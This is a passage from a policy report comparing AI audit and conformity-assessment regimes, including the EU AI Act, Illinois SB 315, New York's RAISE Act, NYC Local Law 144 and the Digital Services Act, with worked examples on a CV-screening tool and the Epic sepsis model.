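The Act has several continuing checks, but few involve anyone independent of the provider, and those that do mostly don't apply to the CV tool.

| Continuing check | Who carries it out | Independent of the provider? | Applies to the CV tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and post-market monitoring | Provider | No | Yes |
| Surveillance of the quality management system | Notified body | Yes | No |
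| Reassessment before a certificate expires | Notified body | Yes | No, because it has no certificate |
| Serious incident reports | Provider, to a public authority | No, although the authority can investigate | Yes |
| Market surveillance | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes, if the authority decides to look |

Surveillance under point 5 of Annex VII is the closest the Act comes to continuous third-party assurance. The notified body periodically audits the provider to check whether it still follows the approved quality management system. The provider must give the notified body access to the places where staff design, develop and test the AI system. The notified body may also retest the AI system during an audit, but because this is optional, it could meet its obligations for years by auditing procedures alone. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for the audits.

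Monitoring results can still reach the notified body indirectly. The provider's quality management system must include post-market monitoring, so an auditor can check whether the provider collects complaints and performance data and acts on them. Jacobs and colleagues consider this link one of the main strengths of Annex VII. Annex VI has no equivalent. The provider of the CV tool reviews its own quality management system once, before sale, and no outsider later checks whether it still works.

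Certificates from notified bodies also expire. Article 44 limits them to five years for AI covered by Annex I and four years for AI covered by Annex III. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a reassessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. A product's underlying model may change several times a year, long before the certificate expires, so most of the protection has to come from surveillance. The CV tool has no certificate to expire or be suspended, though its provider must keep the declaration of conformity up to date "as appropriate".

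Article 72 requires post-market monitoring for all high-risk systems. The provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout its life and evaluate whether it still complies. For the CV tool, this could mean gathering shortlisting rates from employers and looking for a widening gap. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can adapt their plans to their own organisations. That flexibility may produce better plans, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to compare providers' monitoring.

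The provider also has to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider that discovered its tool had unlawfully rejected women would have to report it. Like liability, this duty depends on somebody noticing the problem.

Market surveillance authorities are independent public bodies that can demand documents, inspect companies, order corrections and take products off the market. Under the Omnibus, a national equality body can obtain a high-risk system's documentation through them. But the authorities don't have to examine every high-risk system, so they might never inspect a CV tool that attracts no complaints. They also don't issue a conclusion that an employer could rely on.

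The European Union also made the Commission's AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model. The CV tool's provider buys its model from another company, so a national authority would supervise the tool. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool and could appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor the company. The Office does not have to appoint them, but doing so would bring in outsiders after sale without another change in the law.

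### Dates, standards and notified bodies

Providers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, sets these dates in Article 113 of the Act:

| Type of high-risk AI system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

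The National Law Review confirms that AI used in employment is among the systems whose deadline moved to December 2027. The provider of the CV tool therefore has about a year left to prepare.

The recitals to the Omnibus attribute the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks, which together had made compliance more burdensome than the legislator expected. In an article accepted in March 2026, Jacobs and colleagues described the standards the Commission had requested as still pending, so nobody could yet judge whether those standards would turn duties about fundamental rights into workable tests.

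Notified bodies need a new designation to assess systems under the AI Act. To avoid a gap, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under the Annex I safety laws assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the requirements for products take effect, so a body that applies late could be unavailable when manufacturers need it. The Omnibus also created a list of codes that describe what each body can assess. Among the Annex III uses, only biometrics has codes, so a certifier that wanted to specialise in hiring tools would have no category to apply under.

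Article 111 also exempts a high-risk system from the Act's requirements if it was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, one lawful sale is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Frequent updates may end it sooner for many software products, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that would make the tool safer.

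### Proposals to involve more outsiders

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend third-party assessment to any of the Annex III uses that now rely on internal control, by applying all or part of Annex VII to them. It would do this through a delegated act, a rule the Commission writes itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Omnibus left this power intact.

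Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) want the Commission to use it. Their position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, is titled *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. It urges the German government to press for compulsory outside audits of all high-risk systems, before and after sale. The paper also calls for a central register of audit results and for compulsory external re-auditing or continuous monitoring, which it compares to regular vehicle inspections. Two of the nine contributors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a company that could gain business from such a rule.

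To support its case, the paper cites harms that outsiders exposed and internal checks did not. Its examples include Rotterdam's welfare-fraud detection system, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and a lawsuit over the software company Workday's tools for screening job applicants. The paper overstates the evidence from the lawsuit by treating the court's conditional certification as if it concerned the software's discriminatory effect. The certification was a procedural step that let an age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a group, not a finding that the software discriminated. In both cases the scrutiny came from people other than certifiers, after organisations had started using the software. The cases are therefore better evidence for letting outsiders examine systems in use than for sending every system to a notified body before sale.

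The proposal would also involve the public less than its supporters want. Berendt and colleagues count academics, journalists and affected communities as possible third parties, but only notified bodies can do the work under Annex VII. They also complain that large companies dominate the writing of standards while civil society groups have no vote. If they are right, a notified body that checks a hiring tool against those standards might enforce a definition of fairness that industry chose. They recognise this problem and recommend reforming the standards process as well.

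The strongest objection to the proposal is that it comes too early. Before the Commission extends Annex VII, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Providers won't have a legal duty to use internal control until December 2027, so there is almost no experience to judge it by. The EU has just postponed the requirements, partly because the assessment system wasn't ready. Making thousands more products wait for a certificate could lead it to postpone them again.

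Supporters can answer that the Commission only has to consider these factors, and that evidence from earlier algorithmic systems is relevant. NTIA's point that a requirement pushes the audit industry to mature applies here too, since few certifiers will invest in assessing hiring tools while the law gives them no customers. A delegated act that announced the change several years ahead would address the lack of capacity better than a sudden mandate or an indefinite wait.

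### What the law would have to change

The Commission could take the first steps alone. It could move recruitment from internal control to Annex VII and add a code for employment systems to the list that notified bodies use. A notified body would then have to approve the CV tool's documentation and its provider's quality management system. The tool's certificate would last up to four years, during which the notified body would audit the provider periodically and could suspend the certificate.

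Because the Commission does not have to apply all of Annex VII, it could require a lighter assessment, in which a notified body approves and audits the provider's quality management system but does not examine the tool itself before sale. The body would check, for example, whether the provider actually tests each update and investigates complaints. This would cost less and suit a product that changes often, but a provider can follow good procedures and still sell an unfair tool.

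Even the full version of Annex VII does not provide continuous assurance. Point 5 would need to set a maximum interval between audits and require the notified body to test the current version of the system each time. The provider would also have to send the notified body its monitoring results and serious incident reports as they arise, rather than at the next audit. Article 44 would need to require the notified body to reconsider the certificate when the monitoring results cross an agreed threshold. The Act already requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

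The Commission can update Annex VII only "in light of technical progress", which may not cover new duties of this kind, and it has no power to rewrite Article 44. Parliament and the Council would probably have to pass an ordinary amendment. They would also need one to stop providers of biometric systems from choosing to avoid a notified body when they follow harmonised standards, because the Commission's power to extend Annex VII doesn't cover biometrics. Without that change, a hiring tool might always need a notified body while a facial recognition system might not. Article 111 would need amending as well, or the new duty would not apply to CV tools that were already on sale and whose design hadn't significantly changed.

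## Requiring recurring audits of developers and deployers

A government can also leave a product on sale and require the company behind it to hire an auditor at set intervals. Listed companies, for example, already have to publish audited accounts every year, but they don't need an auditor's permission to keep trading. This suits software that changes often, because a company can release an urgent repair, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without waiting for an assessor. The drawback is that the threat is weaker, since a company that skips an audit usually risks only a fine, whereas a manufacturer can't sell a lift in Europe without a certificate.

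Illinois has passed a law requiring recurring audits of the developers of the most capable models, but the audits don't start until 2028. The evidence on how such requirements work in practice comes from two older laws, one for employers in New York City and one for the largest online platforms in the EU.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for the developers it covers, but Illinois goes further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes this requirement as a move from transparency to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

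The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but they don't need an auditor.

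From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. The developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous.

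The audit duty starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the score passes a certain level. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and added any required safeguards, but would not have to decide whether the level was sensible.

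The law firm Akerman compares this to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the audit's main limit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, by Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, argues that if a developer breaks the law by violating its own framework, it can minimize its legal risk by promising little in that framework. The paper is about New York, but its argument applies equally to Illinois.

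Schwab wants auditors to do more than check compliance. They would also repeat the developer's capability tests, test its safeguards by attacking them, and judge whether its framework is adequate for the risks. Illinois does not explicitly require any of this, although the auditor must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. Schwab concedes that no authoritative standard for an adequate framework exists yet. Until one does, a duty to judge adequacy would give a great deal of discretion to a private firm chosen by the developer. Starting with compliance is therefore defensible, but Illinois does little to stop frameworks from getting weaker. A developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

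The audit also does not cover all of the Act. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different section, so an auditor would review how the framework handles incidents without having to check whether the developer reported them on time. The Act does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, largely lack.

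### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention letting the auditor test the model. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

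Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally must describe and justify what it removes.

Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to obtain some. Yet the section on audits gives them no right to demand one. This gap is strange because the officials who have to decide whether a developer broke its framework may be missing the passages they need to decide.

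Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit duty covers, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Failing to commission the audit or to follow the framework is a violation, but an unfavourable audit report carries no penalty of its own. The report must include any recommendations the auditor makes, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them.

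The Act requires some checks more often than once a year. Developers must send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. But developers produce all of these documents themselves, and only have to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

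Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, renew it annually and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, so the state will know who the developers are well before it sees an audit. The audit requirement starts a year later because lawmakers moved it from 2027 to 2028, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, partly in response to Anthropic and the emergency management agency. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see a report until 2029.

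### New York's law without an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same large developers and defines catastrophic risk the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828, does not require a yearly independent audit. Some descriptions of the Act are out of date on this point, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which lists such an audit among the requirements. A developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it could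 comply by stating that it had used none.

Accounts differ on how New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced included the requirement and that an earlier amendment removed it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state initially passed the requirement, and blames its removal on months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The negotiations also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

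A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can write rules and consider further "reporting or publication requirements", and Schwab suggests that it could draw up criteria for accrediting assessors. Its authority to require audits would be much weaker, because the legislature left them out of the law and the rule-making clause mentions only reporting and publication as possible additions.

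The office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the Act. *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (Compliance Week, 2026) describes the unit's job more broadly, as protecting residents' safety and privacy from harms caused by AI.

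### Federal law and the White House accord

A federal law could replace some of these state duties. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Those audits must also cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit mostly leaves out. Federal proposals such as the FRONTIER Act would have to meet these requirements before a developer could rely on them in Illinois, unless Congress overrode state law. New York accepts federal rules only in place of its incident reporting duty and does not require them to include an audit, so a federal reporting law without audits could satisfy that duty while leaving the Illinois audit in place.

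The White House has used voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

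If the companies keep to that date, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois requires any. But minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. Auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but they can't reach a conclusion about its controls until there are standards to judge them against. And because the accord is voluntary, a company could abandon its commitment and drop its auditor without breaking the law. The accord will be a useful test of OpenAI's argument to NTIA that voluntary commitments can be enough.

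### What happened under New York City's hiring law

New York City has required recurring audits of hiring tools since 2023 under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent bias audit less than a year old. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

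The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups. Suppose the CV-screening tool shortlists 90 of 300 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.67, which the employer has to publish. The auditor makes similar calculations for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, although doing so might break other discrimination laws. The calculation doesn't show whether the tool overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, and it leaves out age and disability. An employer with perfect ratios could still face an age-discrimination claim like the one over Workday's software.

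In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, under 5% of the sample, and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters' use of the CV tool's ranking meets none of these tests, and publish nothing. An applicant who finds nothing on the employer's website can't tell whether the law required it to publish. This uncertainty, to which Wright and colleagues' title refers, is arguably a worse result for a transparency law than a low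 compliance rate that everyone can see.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) heard similar complaints when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. It had not clearly defined which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers decided for themselves.

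The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to explain by disagreement over borderline tools.

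The department relied mainly on complaints, but in about two years it had received only two about these tools. The low number is unsurprising, since rejected applicants can see so little. The city's helpline also misdirected most of the Comptroller's test calls on the subject.

The fines gave employers little reason to comply. They start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, though each day of unlawful use counts separately. Publishing a poor impact ratio could also help a rejected applicant sue, so a cautious lawyer might well advise an employer that staying silent was less risky. Neither the study nor the Comptroller's audit measured whether hiring became fairer at the employers that did comply, so they provide evidence of a failure to get audits done but little evidence of what good audits would achieve.

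### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, avoids several of these weaknesses. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year for platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so a company that disagrees has to challenge the decision openly. The auditor has the right to access relevant data and enter the company's premises.

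The auditor reaches a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each obligation. If its overall opinion is anything other than positive, it makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out. A platform can reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

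Platforms published the first round of reports in late November 2024. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed a single technical obligation would get the same opinion as one that failed twenty. The conclusions on individual obligations are far more informative, especially where the auditor could compare a platform's conduct with a definite rule. It is much harder to audit whether a platform has taken reasonable measures against a risk to public debate, and an auditor in Illinois would struggle for the same reason to judge whether a safety framework was adequate.

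Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would standardise the work, and that ambitious technical methods could get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. They wrote before the platforms published the first audit reports, so they based this forecast on the law and the emerging industry, not on results.

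The Commission also didn't need the audits to start its own cases. It opened an investigation into the social network X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. Two years later it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The case shows what a well-resourced regulator can do by itself, but it doesn't show whether the audits led other platforms to fix problems before the Commission noticed them.

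### Whether Illinois would repeat these faults

Illinois, like New York City, relies on self-declaration. Each developer works out whether its training run passed 10²⁶ operations, and no official designates the companies covered. Self-declaration is less of a problem here than it was for hiring tools. Any of a city's many thousands of employers could be using a ranking tool out of public view, whereas very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they usually announce it. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a missing name should be easy to spot.

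Narrow measures are a more serious problem. Employers in New York City report impact ratios, which may miss the discrimination applicants care about but mean the same thing at every employer. Developers in Illinois will report compliance with promises they wrote themselves, so two developers could both receive clean audits even if one had promised far more than the other. Readers would have to compare the developers' frameworks to discover the difference.

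Illinois could add the missing duty to act on audit findings by copying the Digital Services Act. It could require a developer to respond to each recommendation within a month, publicly where possible, and to explain any refusal. The attorney general would then have a dated record of what the developer knew and chose not to do, without the auditor gaining control of the developer's safety policy.

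Enforcement will depend on the attorney general's staff and on the unredacted evidence they can get. Supporters of mandatory audits sometimes suggest that auditors' concern for their reputations will help with enforcement. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts, as proof that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Schwab uses the same firm to show how commercial ties corrupt an audit, since Andersen was also a consultant to Enron.

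Schwab's reading is more useful to a legislator. Andersen had as much reputation to lose as any auditor, and it approved the accounts anyway. The case therefore supports strict independence rules much more than a bare requirement to hire an auditor. Illinois bans financial interests between the parties but doesn't specify whether consulting work counts as one. California and Virginia have begun work on rules for the auditors themselves.

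### The company that neither law covers

The laws also differ in what they regulate. The Illinois and New York State laws apply to developers and their models, however customers use them, while New York City's law applies to a particular use of any model. For the CV-screening tool, the model supplier might need a yearly audit under Illinois law, mainly about weapons, crime and loss of control, and an employer in New York City might need a yearly bias audit. The software company that sells the tool has no audit duty under the Illinois or New York City law.

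The software company may arrange a bias audit because its customers want one, but the employer remains responsible. Neither law requires a new audit when the tool changes. If the software company rewrote the tool's instructions a month after the bias audit, the employer could keep relying on the old result for another eleven months.

A legislature could close this gap by placing an audit duty on the provider as well. Chicago could probably pass a law on hiring tools and extend it to the companies that sell them, because the wording of Illinois's frontier AI Act is limited to frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act more broadly, as reserving AI regulation exclusively to the state.

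The table compares the recurring duties with the EU AI Act. It includes the RAISE Act to show what a frontier AI law still requires without the audit.

| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | Interval | Assessor's access | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Meeting both thresholds, from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
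| New York RAISE Act | Same developers | Meeting both thresholds, from 1 January 2027 | No audit; disclosure statement every two years | None required | Safety framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of a covered hiring tool | Audit less than a year old | No right in the law | Summary of results | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
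| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Designation by the Commission | At least yearly audit | Relevant data and premises | Audit report and response, within three months | Response to recommendations; fines up to 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, with outside assessors mainly for biometrics and regulated products | First sale, then any substantial modification | No fixed interval for surveillance audits; certificates last up to four or five years | Documentation, development sites and, if other checks fail, the trained model | Database entry for most listed uses; no published audit report | No lawful sale without assessment; suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |

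## Assessing risk from the setting in which a product is used

To decide how closely a product needs checking, an assessor has to rate its deployment context, meaning where people use it, on whom, and with what safeguards. For example, a café owner and a national retailer could buy the same CV-screening tool. The café owner gets a dozen applications, reads them all and glances at the ranking afterwards. The retailer gets 60,000 a year and rejects everyone below a cut-off score without opening their CVs. A fault in the software would do far more harm at the retailer, so the retailer's use needs deeper and more frequent checks.

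### What to ask about a setting

Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out the factors the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Most of these factors would help an assessor rate the risk of any setting. The table groups the main ones, adds foreseeable misuse, and applies them to the retailer.

| Factor | Question about the retailer | Useful evidence |
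|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | What does a wrongly rejected applicant lose, and can the retailer put it right? | Past errors and how long the retailer took to correct them |
| Number and vulnerability of people affected | How many people does the tool score, and who would struggle most to find other work? | Applicant numbers by group, compared with the local workforce |
| Chance to refuse or appeal | Can an applicant ask for a person to read the CV instead? | Requests, appeals and their outcomes |
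| Human checking | Do recruiters catch the tool's mistakes? | Time spent per CV, overrides, tests with planted errors |
| Foreseeable misuse | What else might staff or applicants do with the tool? | Support requests, access logs, hostile testing |

Some of this evidence is easy to misread. A retailer with no appeals may have treated everyone well, or it may never have told applicants that software rejected them. Reversibility is also hard to judge, because a rejected applicant can apply again but someone else now has the job. Under Article 7, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, so an assessor who followed it would rate a discriminatory rejection as hard to undo.

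Human checking is probably the hardest factor to rate, because almost every company claims to do it. Suppose the retailer's recruiters review rejected CVs and overturn 1% of the rejections. Either the tool is nearly always right or the recruiters are approving its rejections without checking them properly. The assessor can find out by planting 50 strong CVs with wrongly low scores and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters overturn. If they overturn five, the retailer's review policy deserves very little credit. If the product were allowed to send rejection emails by itself, the recruiters would have no chance to correct its mistakes first.

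To assess misuse, the assessor has to consider uses beyond those in the provider's instructions. A manager might use the CV tool on existing employees to decide whom to make redundant, a use the provider never tested. Support requests are a good place to find such uses, since customers often ask how to do things the product wasn't built for.

### Rating by a legal list

A legislature can do much of the risk rating in advance. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can look up its product's intended use before it has any customers, and a regulator doesn't have to argue with the provider about how careful those customers will be.

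Article 6(3) softens the list with an exemption, which the CV tool can't use because it profiles people. The exemption covers systems that do one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as reformatting CVs
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- spotting departures from past decisions, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original judgement unless a person properly reviews it
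- preparing material for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. They sort example uses into high-risk, not high-risk, and listed but exempt, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Providers can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules, because the whole system counts, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. For example, a company couldn't avoid it by selling its CV reader and ranking engine separately if the two worked together. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes. The final version should appear by the end of the year,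 according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

The list is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. It puts the café and the retailer in the same category, although one of them barely relies on the tool. It also leaves out a chatbot that lonely teenagers use as a confidant, even though bad advice could seriously harm some of them. Other parts of the Act might apply to the chatbot, including the ban on harmful manipulation, but the high-risk requirements would not. The Commission could not easily fix this omission, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas, and adding a new area would require new legislation.

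### Scoring each case

An assessor could instead score every deployment. A simple way is to rate the severity of harm, the number of people affected and the weakness of human checking from one to five each, then multiply the three ratings. The retailer might score 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 and the café 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, a difference that Annex III does not reflect.

Suppose any score above 20 triggers an outside assessment. The retailer writes a policy that recruiters must review every rejection, and claims one point for human checking instead of four. Its score falls to 15 and it avoids the assessment, even if no recruiter has read the policy. Human checking is tempting to manipulate because it is so easy to promise, while 60,000 applicants are harder to hide.

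Multiplying the scores can also mislead an honest assessor. Software that could kill a patient would score 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 if a single careful clinic used it a few times a year, while a music recommender with millions of inattentive users would score 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. A sensible scheme would set a minimum rating for any product that could kill someone, whatever its other scores.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes a more basic objection. Before anyone can calculate a risk, somebody has to decide whose interests count and how much harm is tolerable, and Fry argues that these decisions tend to reproduce existing inequalities. With some technologies, there is also deep uncertainty, meaning nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. This is a good reason not to fill gaps with a middling score. If nobody knows how often recruiters catch mistakes,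 the assessor should record the rate as unknown and rate the setting as if recruiters catch none.

The two methods work better together. The list can set a default, and an assessor can raise the rating of a use that turns out to be riskier than the legislature expected. A company that wants a lower rating should have to produce evidence from actual use, and a third party should check that evidence.

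### Why laboratory results don't settle the matter

The best-known warning comes from a model that Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplied to American hospitals to alert staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, of between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

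Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers relied partly on when doctors began treatment, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. A model can do well on Epic's test by using a doctor's antibiotic order as a signal, but by then the doctor doesn't need the warning. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. If Epic is right, the published accuracy depended on tuning that each hospital still had to do, which is a reason to test the model at each hospital.

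Epic revised the model in 2022, changing its definition of sepsis, reducing its reliance on antibiotic orders and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients first. The Michigan figure therefore doesn't measure how well the revised model works. Local training should improve accuracy, but it also means that two hospitals may be running noticeably different models under one name, so a test at one is weaker evidence about the other.

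Similar problems affect other products. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that a system that reads CT scans may need to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, so a suitable test depends on the hospital's equipment and patients. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) complain that reports of a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely explain what the 11% refers to, for whom or under what conditions. Staff can also spend more time verifying a correct answer than it saves them. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own sponsor-funded testing forum, but the sepsis case supports their general point.

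One remedy is field testing, which *Reality Check* (2025) describes as observing people while they use a product over several sessions under partly controlled conditions. An assessor can go further and test in the workplace. At the retailer, the tool could first score 2,000 applicants while recruiters made their decisions without seeing the scores. The retailer could then switch the tool on for some vacancies and measure how its recruiters' decisions changed. The retailer would also have to interview a random sample of the people the tool would reject to learn about them. This testing takes months, and once the tool is on, its mistakes harm real applicants. Laboratory tests are still useful for catching obvious faults before the tool is switched on.

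### Singapore's assurance pilot

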